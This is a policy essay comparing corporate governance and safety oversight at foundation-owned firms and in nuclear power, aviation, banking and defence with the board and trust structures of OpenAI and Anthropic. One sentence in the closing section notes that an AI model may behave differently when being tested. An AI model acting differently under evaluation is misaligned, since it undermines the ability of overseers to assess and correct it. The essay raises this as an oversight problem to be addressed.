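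*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes how the Danish authority makes sure that these foundations obey the law and their charters. A foundation needs the authority's approval to change its charter or to make an extraordinary decision that might endanger its purpose. The authority can replace the board, but only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case. It cannot intervene in business decisions, and poor management is not a violation. Private citizens generally cannot sue the directors for mismanagement either.

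### Votes with and without a stake in the profits

A foundation that owns shares gets part of its income from dividends. This gives it a reason to watch the business closely and the money to hire people who can. Anthropic's Trust elects directors but has no economic rights, so its trustees gain nothing financially when the company is run well, and the Trust has no income of its own to spend on oversight.

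A foundation or trust that owns a stake in the company it is supposed to restrain has a conflict of interest, because an owner like the OpenAI Foundation loses money whenever a safety delay lowers the company's value.

Bosch, the German engineering group, shows that a company can separate voting rights from rights to its profits and still prosper. Its charitable foundation owns almost all of the equity but has no votes, which belong to a separate management body. Thomsen thinks this was probably done for tax reasons, because the state of Baden-Württemberg exempts a foundation only if it stays out of managing its company. The separation makes the people who vote at Bosch similar to Anthropic's trustees. However, most of Anthropic's profits belong to founders, employees and investors, who can push for more of them, while the charity entitled to most of Bosch's profits cannot.

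### Survival, debt and profits

*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of how these companies behave, compared 394 Danish companies owned by foundations with about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The growth figures in the table come from an earlier Danish study that Thomsen reviews.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
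| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of assets financed by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Average yearly growth, 2000–12 | 4.8% | 6.7% |

Foundation-owned companies carry substantially less debt than other companies. After allowing for size, industry and profits, Thomsen and colleagues found that these companies financed 11 percentage points more of their assets with owners' money. The gap was 8 points among larger companies and 6 points in comparison with family firms. Companies with less debt can survive a bad year more easily.

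The evidence of a longer time horizon is weaker. The index combines nine measures of investment, employment and finance, and foundation ownership raised the score by only about 0.01 after the same adjustments. Most of that increase came from the finance measures. On the investment measures, foundation-owned companies scored no better than family firms and lower than other large companies. Foundations seem to make companies financially cautious, but there is little evidence here that they make companies invest more for the distant future.

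Managers also stay longer in foundation-owned companies, other things being equal. But a year of losses increased managers' departures more there than in family firms, perhaps because it is easier for a foundation to dismiss a manager than for a family to dismiss a relative.

Thomsen concludes that foundation-owned companies are roughly as profitable as others. In Denmark, the large ones earn more on their assets than other large companies, while the small ones earn less than other small companies. Draheim and Franke (2017) matched German foundation-owned companies with similar firms and found that the foundation-owned companies performed slightly worse financially and were more labour-intensive.

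At the average growth rates in the table, a company with $100 million in sales would reach about $176 million after twelve years under a foundation and $218 million under other owners. Thomsen suggests that foundation-owned companies grow more slowly because foundations avoid borrowing for acquisitions and don't want to dilute their control by issuing shares.

A company's returns may also depend on how many directors it shares with the foundation that owns it. Hansmann and Thomsen studied 110 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Those that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned a 6.4% return on assets, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more. Returns were highest when the shared directors made up no more than a quarter of the foundation's board, which usually meant one or two people. Companies with no shared directors earned less, possibly because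 their foundations knew too little about the business.

These figures don't prove that separate boards cause higher profits. Successful companies can more easily afford separate directors and offices, and Hansmann and Thomsen think the raw differences are too large to be due to governance alone. The relationship disappeared when they looked only at changes within each company over time, but boards changed so little in those years that this test was unlikely to detect one.

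Some evidence suggests that foundation ownership also serves the public's interests. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which foundation-owned companies outperformed conventional ones on sustainability, and Thomsen reports that they pay employees well and dismiss them less often. Industrial foundations have an interest in such findings and fund some of the research. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to build an international database of foundation-owned companies.

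### The selection problem

Founders rarely give a failing company to a foundation. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year, 600 close within thirty years, and the founders of ten survivors then transfer their companies to foundations. The comparison group includes all 600 that closed, but none of those ten could have closed in that time, so foundation-owned companies will seem to survive longer even if foundation ownership has no effect.

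A typical founder might hand over a company to a foundation some 30 years after starting it, so Thomsen and colleagues looked at companies that had already reached 30. By the age of 60, about 80% of the ordinary companies had gone, compared with 30% of those owned by foundations. Starting at age 30 removes the early failures from the comparison, but foundations may still have received the strongest of the survivors. The companies counted as gone include some that merged or were taken over. Many charters require a foundation to keep its majority, so part of the advantage reflects a rule against selling.

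Hansmann and Thomsen argue that early success cannot explain everything. Half of the companies in their sample had belonged to a foundation for more than five decades, and a badly governed company would probably have used up its founder's advantages by then. The best test is to follow companies that change owners. Johan Kuhn and Thomsen compared Danish companies that switched to foundation ownership with similar ones that didn't. They found no significant change in performance, so foundation ownership may neither improve a good company nor ruin it.

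Denmark's savings banks are a less encouraging case. After a 1988 change in the law, 17 savings associations became companies controlled by foundations, without a successful founder who had chosen the arrangement. Only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed weak monitoring by the foundations. The law had required most of a foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2011. Many ordinary banks also failed in those years, but the episode suggests foundation ownership does not by itself make a company prudent.

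### How a foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

Novo Nordisk launched Wegovy in 2021 and became Europe's most valuable company, then lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. By the summer of 2025, Novo Nordisk had issued several profit warnings and was replacing its chief executive. BNN Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk shareholders approve new board chair* (2025) reports that Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the Novo Nordisk Foundation, thought the company's board had reacted too slowly to its decline in the United States. Sørensen had run the company until 2016. His foundation owned about 28% of the capital but had 77% of the votes.

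Both boards agreed that the company needed new directors, but not on how many. According to Novo Nordisk (2025), its board wanted to add a few people with particular skills and keep some continuity, while the Foundation wanted "a more extensive reconfiguration". The directors knew they would lose a vote. On 21 October they called a special shareholders' meeting, and seven of the eight directors elected by shareholders, including the chair, Helge Lund, said they would not stand again. The eighth, who ran the Foundation's holding company, stayed, as did four directors elected by employees.

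The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed Sørensen as the company's new chair for two to three years, to support the new chief executive's plans and find a long-term successor. It argued that the change could not wait until the company's annual meeting in March. Sørensen gave up the chair of the holding company but kept the chair of the Foundation. Shareholders elected him at a meeting on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement.

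Other investors objected but could not stop him because together they had only 23% of the votes. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder, abstained without giving a reason, according to The Financial Express' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote* reports that CalSTRS, a pension fund for California teachers, voted against the Foundation's candidates.

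Investors had good reason to worry about Sørensen's two positions, because the Foundation is supposed to judge the company's board and he now led both. Since 2011 Danish law has forbidden one person from chairing both a savings bank and the foundation that controls it, but that rule doesn't cover drug companies. The public authority probably couldn't intervene either, since choosing a company's directors is a business decision. The concern has eased slightly since then. Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* page now lists five of the eight shareholder-elected directors as independent, although the Foundation can still replace them all.

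A year later, in the third quarter of 2026, Novo Nordisk's adjusted operating profit rose 27% at constant exchange rates, and the company raised its forecast for full-year sales from a fall of up to 6% to a change of between −2% and +2% (trend.at's *Starke Wegovy-Nachfrage beschert Novo Nordisk Gewinnsprung* (2026)). Net profit nevertheless fell 16%, according to dpa-AFX's *Novo Nordisk Q3 Adj. Operating Profit Increases, Obesity Sales Up 22%* (2026). Executives have also continued to leave. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026), in *Otte udskiftninger på to år*, count eight members of the executive team who have left or announced their departure since spring 2025.

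The new board cannot take much credit for the recovery yet. A Wegovy pill brought in about 5.4 billion kroner in the quarter, but the company had applied for American approval before the board changed. The old board had also appointed the chief executive whose plans the Foundation supported.

The episode shows that a guardian with secure votes can replace a board within a month, over the objections of its directors and some large investors. OpenAI's directors failed to uphold their decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023, when the staff threatened to leave. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation wanted the company to sell more, and a guardian that demanded a costly delay would probably face much stronger resistance from employees and suppliers.

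### The Scott Trust and Patagonia

The Scott Trust owns the company that publishes the *Guardian*, a British newspaper. John Scott, whose family owned the paper, created the trust in 1936 to secure the paper's financial and editorial independence permanently, after two deaths in the family had exposed it to heavy inheritance taxes. The trust became a limited company in 2008 but kept its name and purpose. It appoints the editor, so it has a more direct say in the top job than Anthropic's trustees, who can't choose a chief executive.

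The trust also has its own endowment, which has grown to around £1.3 billion since the *Guardian*'s parent company sold its stake in Auto Trader, a car sales business, for about £600 million in 2014. The trust can cover losses of tens of millions of pounds in a bad year without asking investors for money. But this independence protects only what the trust's purpose covers. In December 2024 the trust agreed to sell the *Observer*, the *Guardian*'s Sunday sister paper, despite strikes against the sale by journalists at both papers.

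Patagonia divides votes and money much as Bosch does. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. They gave the other 98%, which has no votes, to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that spends its money on protecting nature. Patagonia reinvests the profit it needs and pays the rest to Holdfast. It expected these payments to be about $100 million a year.

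American tax law helps explain this design. Thomsen notes that since 1969 the law has generally limited a private foundation and people connected with it to 20% of a company's voting stock. Holdfast is a different kind of nonprofit and holds no voting stock.

Like Anthropic's Trust, Patagonia's is a purpose trust that can influence who sits on the board. But Patagonia's trust holds all the voting shares, and the company has no outside investors to satisfy. The Chouinard family still guides the trust, so the arrangement has not yet had to work without them.

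### What AI developers share with these companies, and what they lack

| Company | Who holds the guardian's votes | Who gets the profits | Who can call the guardian to account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation, with 77% | All shareholders; the foundation has about 28% | A Danish public authority |
| The *Guardian* | The Scott Trust, with all of them | The Scott Trust | Mainly the trust's own board |
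| Patagonia | A purpose trust, with all of them | Almost entirely a nonprofit | Mainly the founding family |
| OpenAI | A foundation that appoints every director | All stockholders; the foundation had 26% in October 2025 | Two attorneys general |
| Anthropic | A trust that elects four of seven directors | Stockholders; the trust gets nothing | The company and large, long-standing stockholders |

OpenAI is closer to the Danish model because its Foundation has both control and a large economic stake, and public officials supervise it. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors (82%) also sit on the company's board, an overlap far above the level at which Danish companies earned the most. Anthropic's Trust shares no members with the company's board, and in Denmark having no overlap was also associated with lower returns.

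AI developers spend heavily on research, which should help them perform well under foundation ownership. Thomsen reports that research spending is associated with better performance among foundation-owned companies, but not among others. An owner that cannot sell may be more willing to wait for research to pay off.

The need for capital is a much greater obstacle. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their growth with their own cash. Novo Nordisk and Patagonia had been profitable for decades, and the *Guardian* has its endowment. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a long record of steady profits, and both have relied on outside money to buy computing power. An endowment the size of the Scott Trust's would pay for a tiny fraction of the computing power that Anthropic has agreed to buy.

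A foundation can keep control of its company by letting it grow more slowly, as the Danish foundations do. Carlsberg can do this at little risk, because people will still want beer in ten years. An AI developer might also survive growing two percentage points a year more slowly, but its leaders believe they would lose influence over how others build the technology if they fell behind. As long as they believe this, they will keep raising money from people who want a return.

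A Danish founder's gift is also much harder to undo. Only bankruptcy or the public authority can end an industrial foundation, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, can apparently overrule the Trust. Anthropic's trustees also have to restrain the people who created their positions. Directors of Danish foundations rarely do, because the founders have usually died or retired by the time the foundation has to act alone.

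## Board oversight of safety in nuclear power, aviation, banking and defence

Danish foundations have rarely had to stop their companies from hurting anyone, but a private company in nuclear power, aviation, banking or defence can cause damage that far exceeds its own value. Each of these industries has its own way of making directors pay attention to that risk, and in all four a public authority can also halt the work. These checks have a mixed record, and their failures are as useful as their successes for judging AI developers.

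### Nuclear power and its private inspectors

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The companies that owned America's nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants alongside the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO has "a very intrusive process" for assessing a utility's performance (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026).

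INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including staff on loan from other utilities. The team watches operators at work, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. The plant's chief executive hears the result in person, and the industry's chief executives see one another's ratings at a private meeting. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to top executives' involvement and harsh private criticism, not to fines or public embarrassment.

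INPO is run by executives of the utilities it grades. In 2007 its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's own account in a document published by the NRC. That would normally be a reason to distrust the grades, but nuclear companies have a financial interest in one another's safety. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024) reports that a single member-owned insurer covers essentially all American nuclear utility property. The insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, and a badly rated plant has almost no other source of cover. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers. The limit is more than $150 million per reactor, so a company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.5 billion for another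 company's accident.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut a US nuclear plant, and control-room operators are expected to stop a reactor they believe is unsafe. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, has no power to shut a plant. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. After the closure, INPO told the owner that senior management was at fault, and within months the company's president and chairman had both left. INPO's opinion evidently carried more weight once the regulator had acted.

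American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% by the late 2000s. Those figures measure reliability better than safety, and stricter regulation and more experienced operators contributed to the improvement along with INPO, the industry's own inspection body. INPO and the federal regulator also both missed a serious problem at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

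The government's part of this system is shrinking. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes to its inspections. Together with other recent and proposed changes, they cut baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency cites 25 years of safe operation. It is also phasing out the mock terrorist attacks it runs at every plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) links that decision to growing interference by the Trump administration.

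Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join. These start-ups lack the utilities' shared experience of the Three Mile Island accident and are racing one another to build reactors, so they resemble AI developers more than the older utilities do.

### Boeing and the duty to monitor

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than most other countries' regulators.

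Stockholders sued Boeing's directors in Delaware under the duty to monitor, which the state's Court of Chancery set out in *Caremark* (1996). Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore that system's warnings. The duty to monitor is part of the duty of loyalty, so a company's charter cannot exempt directors from damages for breaching it.

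For two decades such suits almost always failed. The judge in the Boeing case called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" (Mondaq, 2021). The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened such claims in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit over contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that killed three people. The company had followed some food-safety rules, but its board had no system of its own for hearing about food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* lists later cases involving a drug developer and a car-parts supplier.

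In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the Boeing suit proceed. She found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, according to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021). They alleged that before the first crash the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it, and that between the crashes the directors ignored red flags. The case had not reached trial, but the plaintiffs had drawn these allegations from Boeing's own board papers. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) warned other directors that if the papers showed no discussion of safety, the judge was willing to infer that none had happened. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company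 Derivative Litigation*.

The directors settled for $237.5 million, a sum that JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* calls "staggering". It was about 1% of what the crashes had cost Boeing by 2020, which Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* puts at $22.5 billion. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety expertise and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who work on the FAA's behalf.

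In 2019 Boeing's board created a committee for aerospace safety and dismissed the chief executive. Yet in January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. The regulator, the FAA, then stopped Boeing from increasing MAX production, which hurt the company. A board's safety committee can ask for reports, but they have to describe what is happening on the factory floor.

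The duty to monitor already applies to the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI, because both are Delaware companies. A court would very likely treat catastrophic misuse as mission critical for a company whose charter is about the safe development of AI. A stockholder could probably sue over a breach of the duty to monitor without the minimum stake required to sue over the balancing duty. The risk of such a suit gives directors a personal reason to ask for safety reports and to have their questions recorded in the minutes.

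The board's duty of oversight mainly requires directors to listen. If they read a worrying report, debate it in good faith and approve the release, they have probably met it. Courts have also been more willing to enforce the duty when a company broke the law than when a legal business risk turned out badly, which makes statutes such as California's SB 53 more useful than their small fines suggest. Because a suit for breach of the duty belongs to the company, damages depend on the company's losses. If a disaster hurt outsiders but cost the developer nothing, stockholders would have little to recover.

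### Banks and the chief risk officer

American rules require a large bank's board to have a risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large firm. The bank must also have a chief risk officer, who reports to both that committee and the chief executive. If the chief executive dismisses a warning, the risk officer can take it to the directors without permission.

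Government supervisors examine a bank's confidential records and warn it of problems it must fix. They can limit its business or remove its executives, and the authority that granted its charter can close it. From 2018 to 2025, for example, the Federal Reserve prevented Wells Fargo from growing because of widespread abuses of its customers. An AI developer's board has no comparable government authority backing its requests for information.

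Silicon Valley Bank had most of these protections and still failed in March 2023. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, about a quarter of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank the next morning.

The bank had no working chief risk officer for much of the preceding year. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022, and her successor started in December, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Interest rates rose steeply in those eight months. The bank's own model had shown that higher rates would seriously hurt it. In 2022 managers responded by changing the model's assumptions, which lowered the reported risk without changing the bonds the bank held. An AI developer could similarly redefine a danger threshold that a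 new model is about to cross.

Supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses. The bank had 31 open warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks (Reg Report, *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also its own supervisors, who underestimated the problems as the bank grew and did too little about those they found. Michael Barr, who led the review, called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" (Zahn, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, 2023).

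Barr also blamed a shift towards gentler supervision after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* disputes this and puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate rises. Rising rates did trigger the losses, but a bank employs risk managers largely to prepare for such changes, so this explanation does not excuse the board.

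Silicon Valley Bank's recent profits had looked healthy, which made it easier to postpone hard decisions. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) therefore recommended that supervisors look at future risks as well as current financial results. The same advice suits the board of an AI developer whose models have caused no disaster so far.

### Defence contractors and the owners who may not vote

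The US government sometimes needs a foreign-owned company to do classified work. The owner could use its votes to replace the managers and demand the secrets, so the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) requires the company to change its board before receiving classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* describes the two main arrangements for companies under foreign control.

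Under a **special security agreement**, the foreign owner keeps some board seats and some say in how the business is run. Outside directors, who must be US citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company, must outnumber the owner's representatives. The outside directors and the cleared executives form a committee that oversees classified work, and the owner's representatives may not see classified information. BAE Systems, Inc., the US subsidiary of a British defence company, has this arrangement. A former head of the US Navy chairs its board, according to BAE Systems' *Outside Directors*.

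Under a **proxy agreement**, the owner gives up almost all of its votes to three US citizens with security clearances, who sit on the board and elect the other directors. The owner keeps a veto over selling a substantial part of the assets, pledging the stock, merging, dissolving the company and filing for bankruptcy. It still owns the shares and can profit from them.

Verstein (2018), in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*, found about 400 companies with government-approved directors, including 76 with proxy holders. The owner nominates the first proxy holders, subject to the agency's approval. They then choose their own successors, though the owner may reject up to three candidates for a vacancy. Their pay is fixed for their tenure. The owner can remove a proxy holder only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and only after the agency has approved a replacement. Outside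 directors are nearly as secure, and a former senior official could not recall any removals in five years.

The proxy agreement for foreign-owned defence contractors is the existing arrangement most similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In both, outsiders who do not share in the profits choose directors and their own successors. But proxy holders sit on the board, so they can see the company's records directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The agreements also purport to override the directors' ordinary duties to stockholders, so a government-approved director can put national security first without having to balance it against profit. Most importantly, the foreign owner cannot vote to end the arrangement. If the owner stops cooperating, the company loses its security clearance and its classified contracts.

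The protection costs money. In 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American manufacturer. It withdrew when the government insisted on a proxy agreement, and the next offer was $385 million. Verstein uses the $65 million difference as a rough estimate of what it costs to shut the owner out, though he admits that Thomson's bid may have been higher because it wanted the secrets. He also heard complaints about directors whom companies could not remove, including one about a retired senior officer who did not know how to use a laptop.

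The insulation also fails sometimes. Verstein describes a proxy holder whom the company also hired as chief executive, paying him almost six times his proxy fee. The agency did not notice at first, and he remained a proxy holder after it did. BAE withheld security reports on the F-35 fighter from the government for two years, claiming they were legally privileged. In one year, 1.7% of companies with foreign influence received poor security ratings, compared with 0.7% of others. The higher rate gives no sign that these agreements remove the risk, but it does not show that they fail, because the government applies them to riskier companies.

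The agency responsible for the agreements is also overstretched. It carries out less than 40% of its required inspections, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. GAO counted 479 staff for more than 12,500 sites, or about 26 sites each. The government also wants to check many more companies for foreign influence, including ones that do no classified work. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) puts the number at nearly 40,000.

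### The four industries and AI developers compared

The last row covers only Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with mission guardians.

| Industry | Who may act? | On which decisions? | With what information? | At what cost to themselves? | Who can remove them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | The NRC; INPO through pressure | The NRC can close a plant; INPO rates it | Inspectors at the plant; visiting teams from other utilities | INPO's directors share the cost of others' accidents | The president can dismiss NRC commissioners; member utilities elect INPO's board |
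| Aviation | The FAA; the maker's board | Certifying, grounding and production; the board can act on anything | Largely the maker's own staff | Directors risk a lawsuit, but insurers usually pay | The president, for the FAA's head; stockholders, for directors |
| Banking | Supervisors; the bank's board | Growth, management and closure | Confidential records; the risk officer's reports | A risk officer may lose a job; supervisors have no stake in profits | The bank can replace its risk officer but not its supervisors |
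| Defence | DCSA; proxy holders or outside directors | Access to secrets; with proxy holders, nearly all business | Full company records; annual reports to the agency | A fixed fee, but perhaps fewer future board seats | The owner, with the agency's approval |
| AI | OpenAI's safety committee; Anthropic's trustees through directors | Releases at OpenAI; four board seats at Anthropic | Mostly company staff, with some outside reviews | Most OpenAI Foundation directors also serve the company; Anthropic's trustees own no stock | Mainly fellow directors at OpenAI; apparently founders and employees at Anthropic |

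### What could work for AI

INPO and the proxy agreements have worked best where a company needed the continuing approval of someone it could not outvote. A utility that ignores INPO risks trouble with its insurer and the NRC, and a contractor that ignores its proxy holders risks losing its security clearance. But power alone was not enough. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had the authority to act and 31 written warnings on record, but they hesitated. Boeing's directors could have grounded the MAX, but they received no regular reports that would have prompted them to consider it.

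AI developers in the United States do not generally need a licence to release a model, so their boards lack the pressure that licensing creates. Government contracts could supply some of that pressure, as they do in defence, but a buyer protects its own interests. The government-approved proxy holders who oversee some foreign-owned defence contractors guard secrets because the Pentagon wants secrecy. When the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to give way in February 2026, a director who needed the government's approval might have found it harder to refuse.

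The hazards of AI are also harder to measure. A nuclear inspector can look for corrosion, and decades of operation show how often pumps fail. An AI evaluator has to estimate what someone could do with a new model before they have tried, and the model may behave differently during a test. A rating from 1 to 5 would therefore mean much less for a model than for a reactor. Good measurement methods do not guarantee safety either. Bankers have known how to calculate interest-rate risk for decades, but Silicon Valley Bank still changed its assumptions when the results were unfavourable. At an AI developer, inspectors could usefully begin with the simpler procedural checks that an internal auditor would make.

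Competition is probably the largest obstacle to copying INPO in AI. Most nuclear utilities served separate regions when they founded it, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without risking their customers. An AI developer that lets a rival's engineers inspect its unreleased models could quickly lose its lead. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling. It argued that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its "lowest-performing members", as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports. The same applies to AI, where one company's disaster could bring restrictions on all developers. But the nuclear industry had only 26 owners of 66 sites, and the commission saw obstacles to transferring the model even to oil.

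Independent inspectors could avoid much of that problem by working on the developer's own computers, as METR's staff have done at Anthropic. They could give every developer a private rating and show the ratings to all the chief executives together. The inspectors should not also lobby for the industry. The oil commission thought lobbying compromised the American Petroleum Institute as a source of safety standards, according to Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks*. A shared insurance fund would give the developers a reason to care about one another's ratings, but its members would have to agree on the cost of a catastrophe before one has happened.

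An AI developer could adopt the banks' rule about risk officers without its rivals' agreement. Anthropic, for example, could have its responsible scaling officer report directly to the board's safety and risk committee, and require the committee's consent to dismiss the officer. Silicon Valley Bank went eight months without a chief risk officer, which suggests that Anthropic's managers should also need the full board's approval to release a significantly more capable model while the scaling officer's post is vacant.
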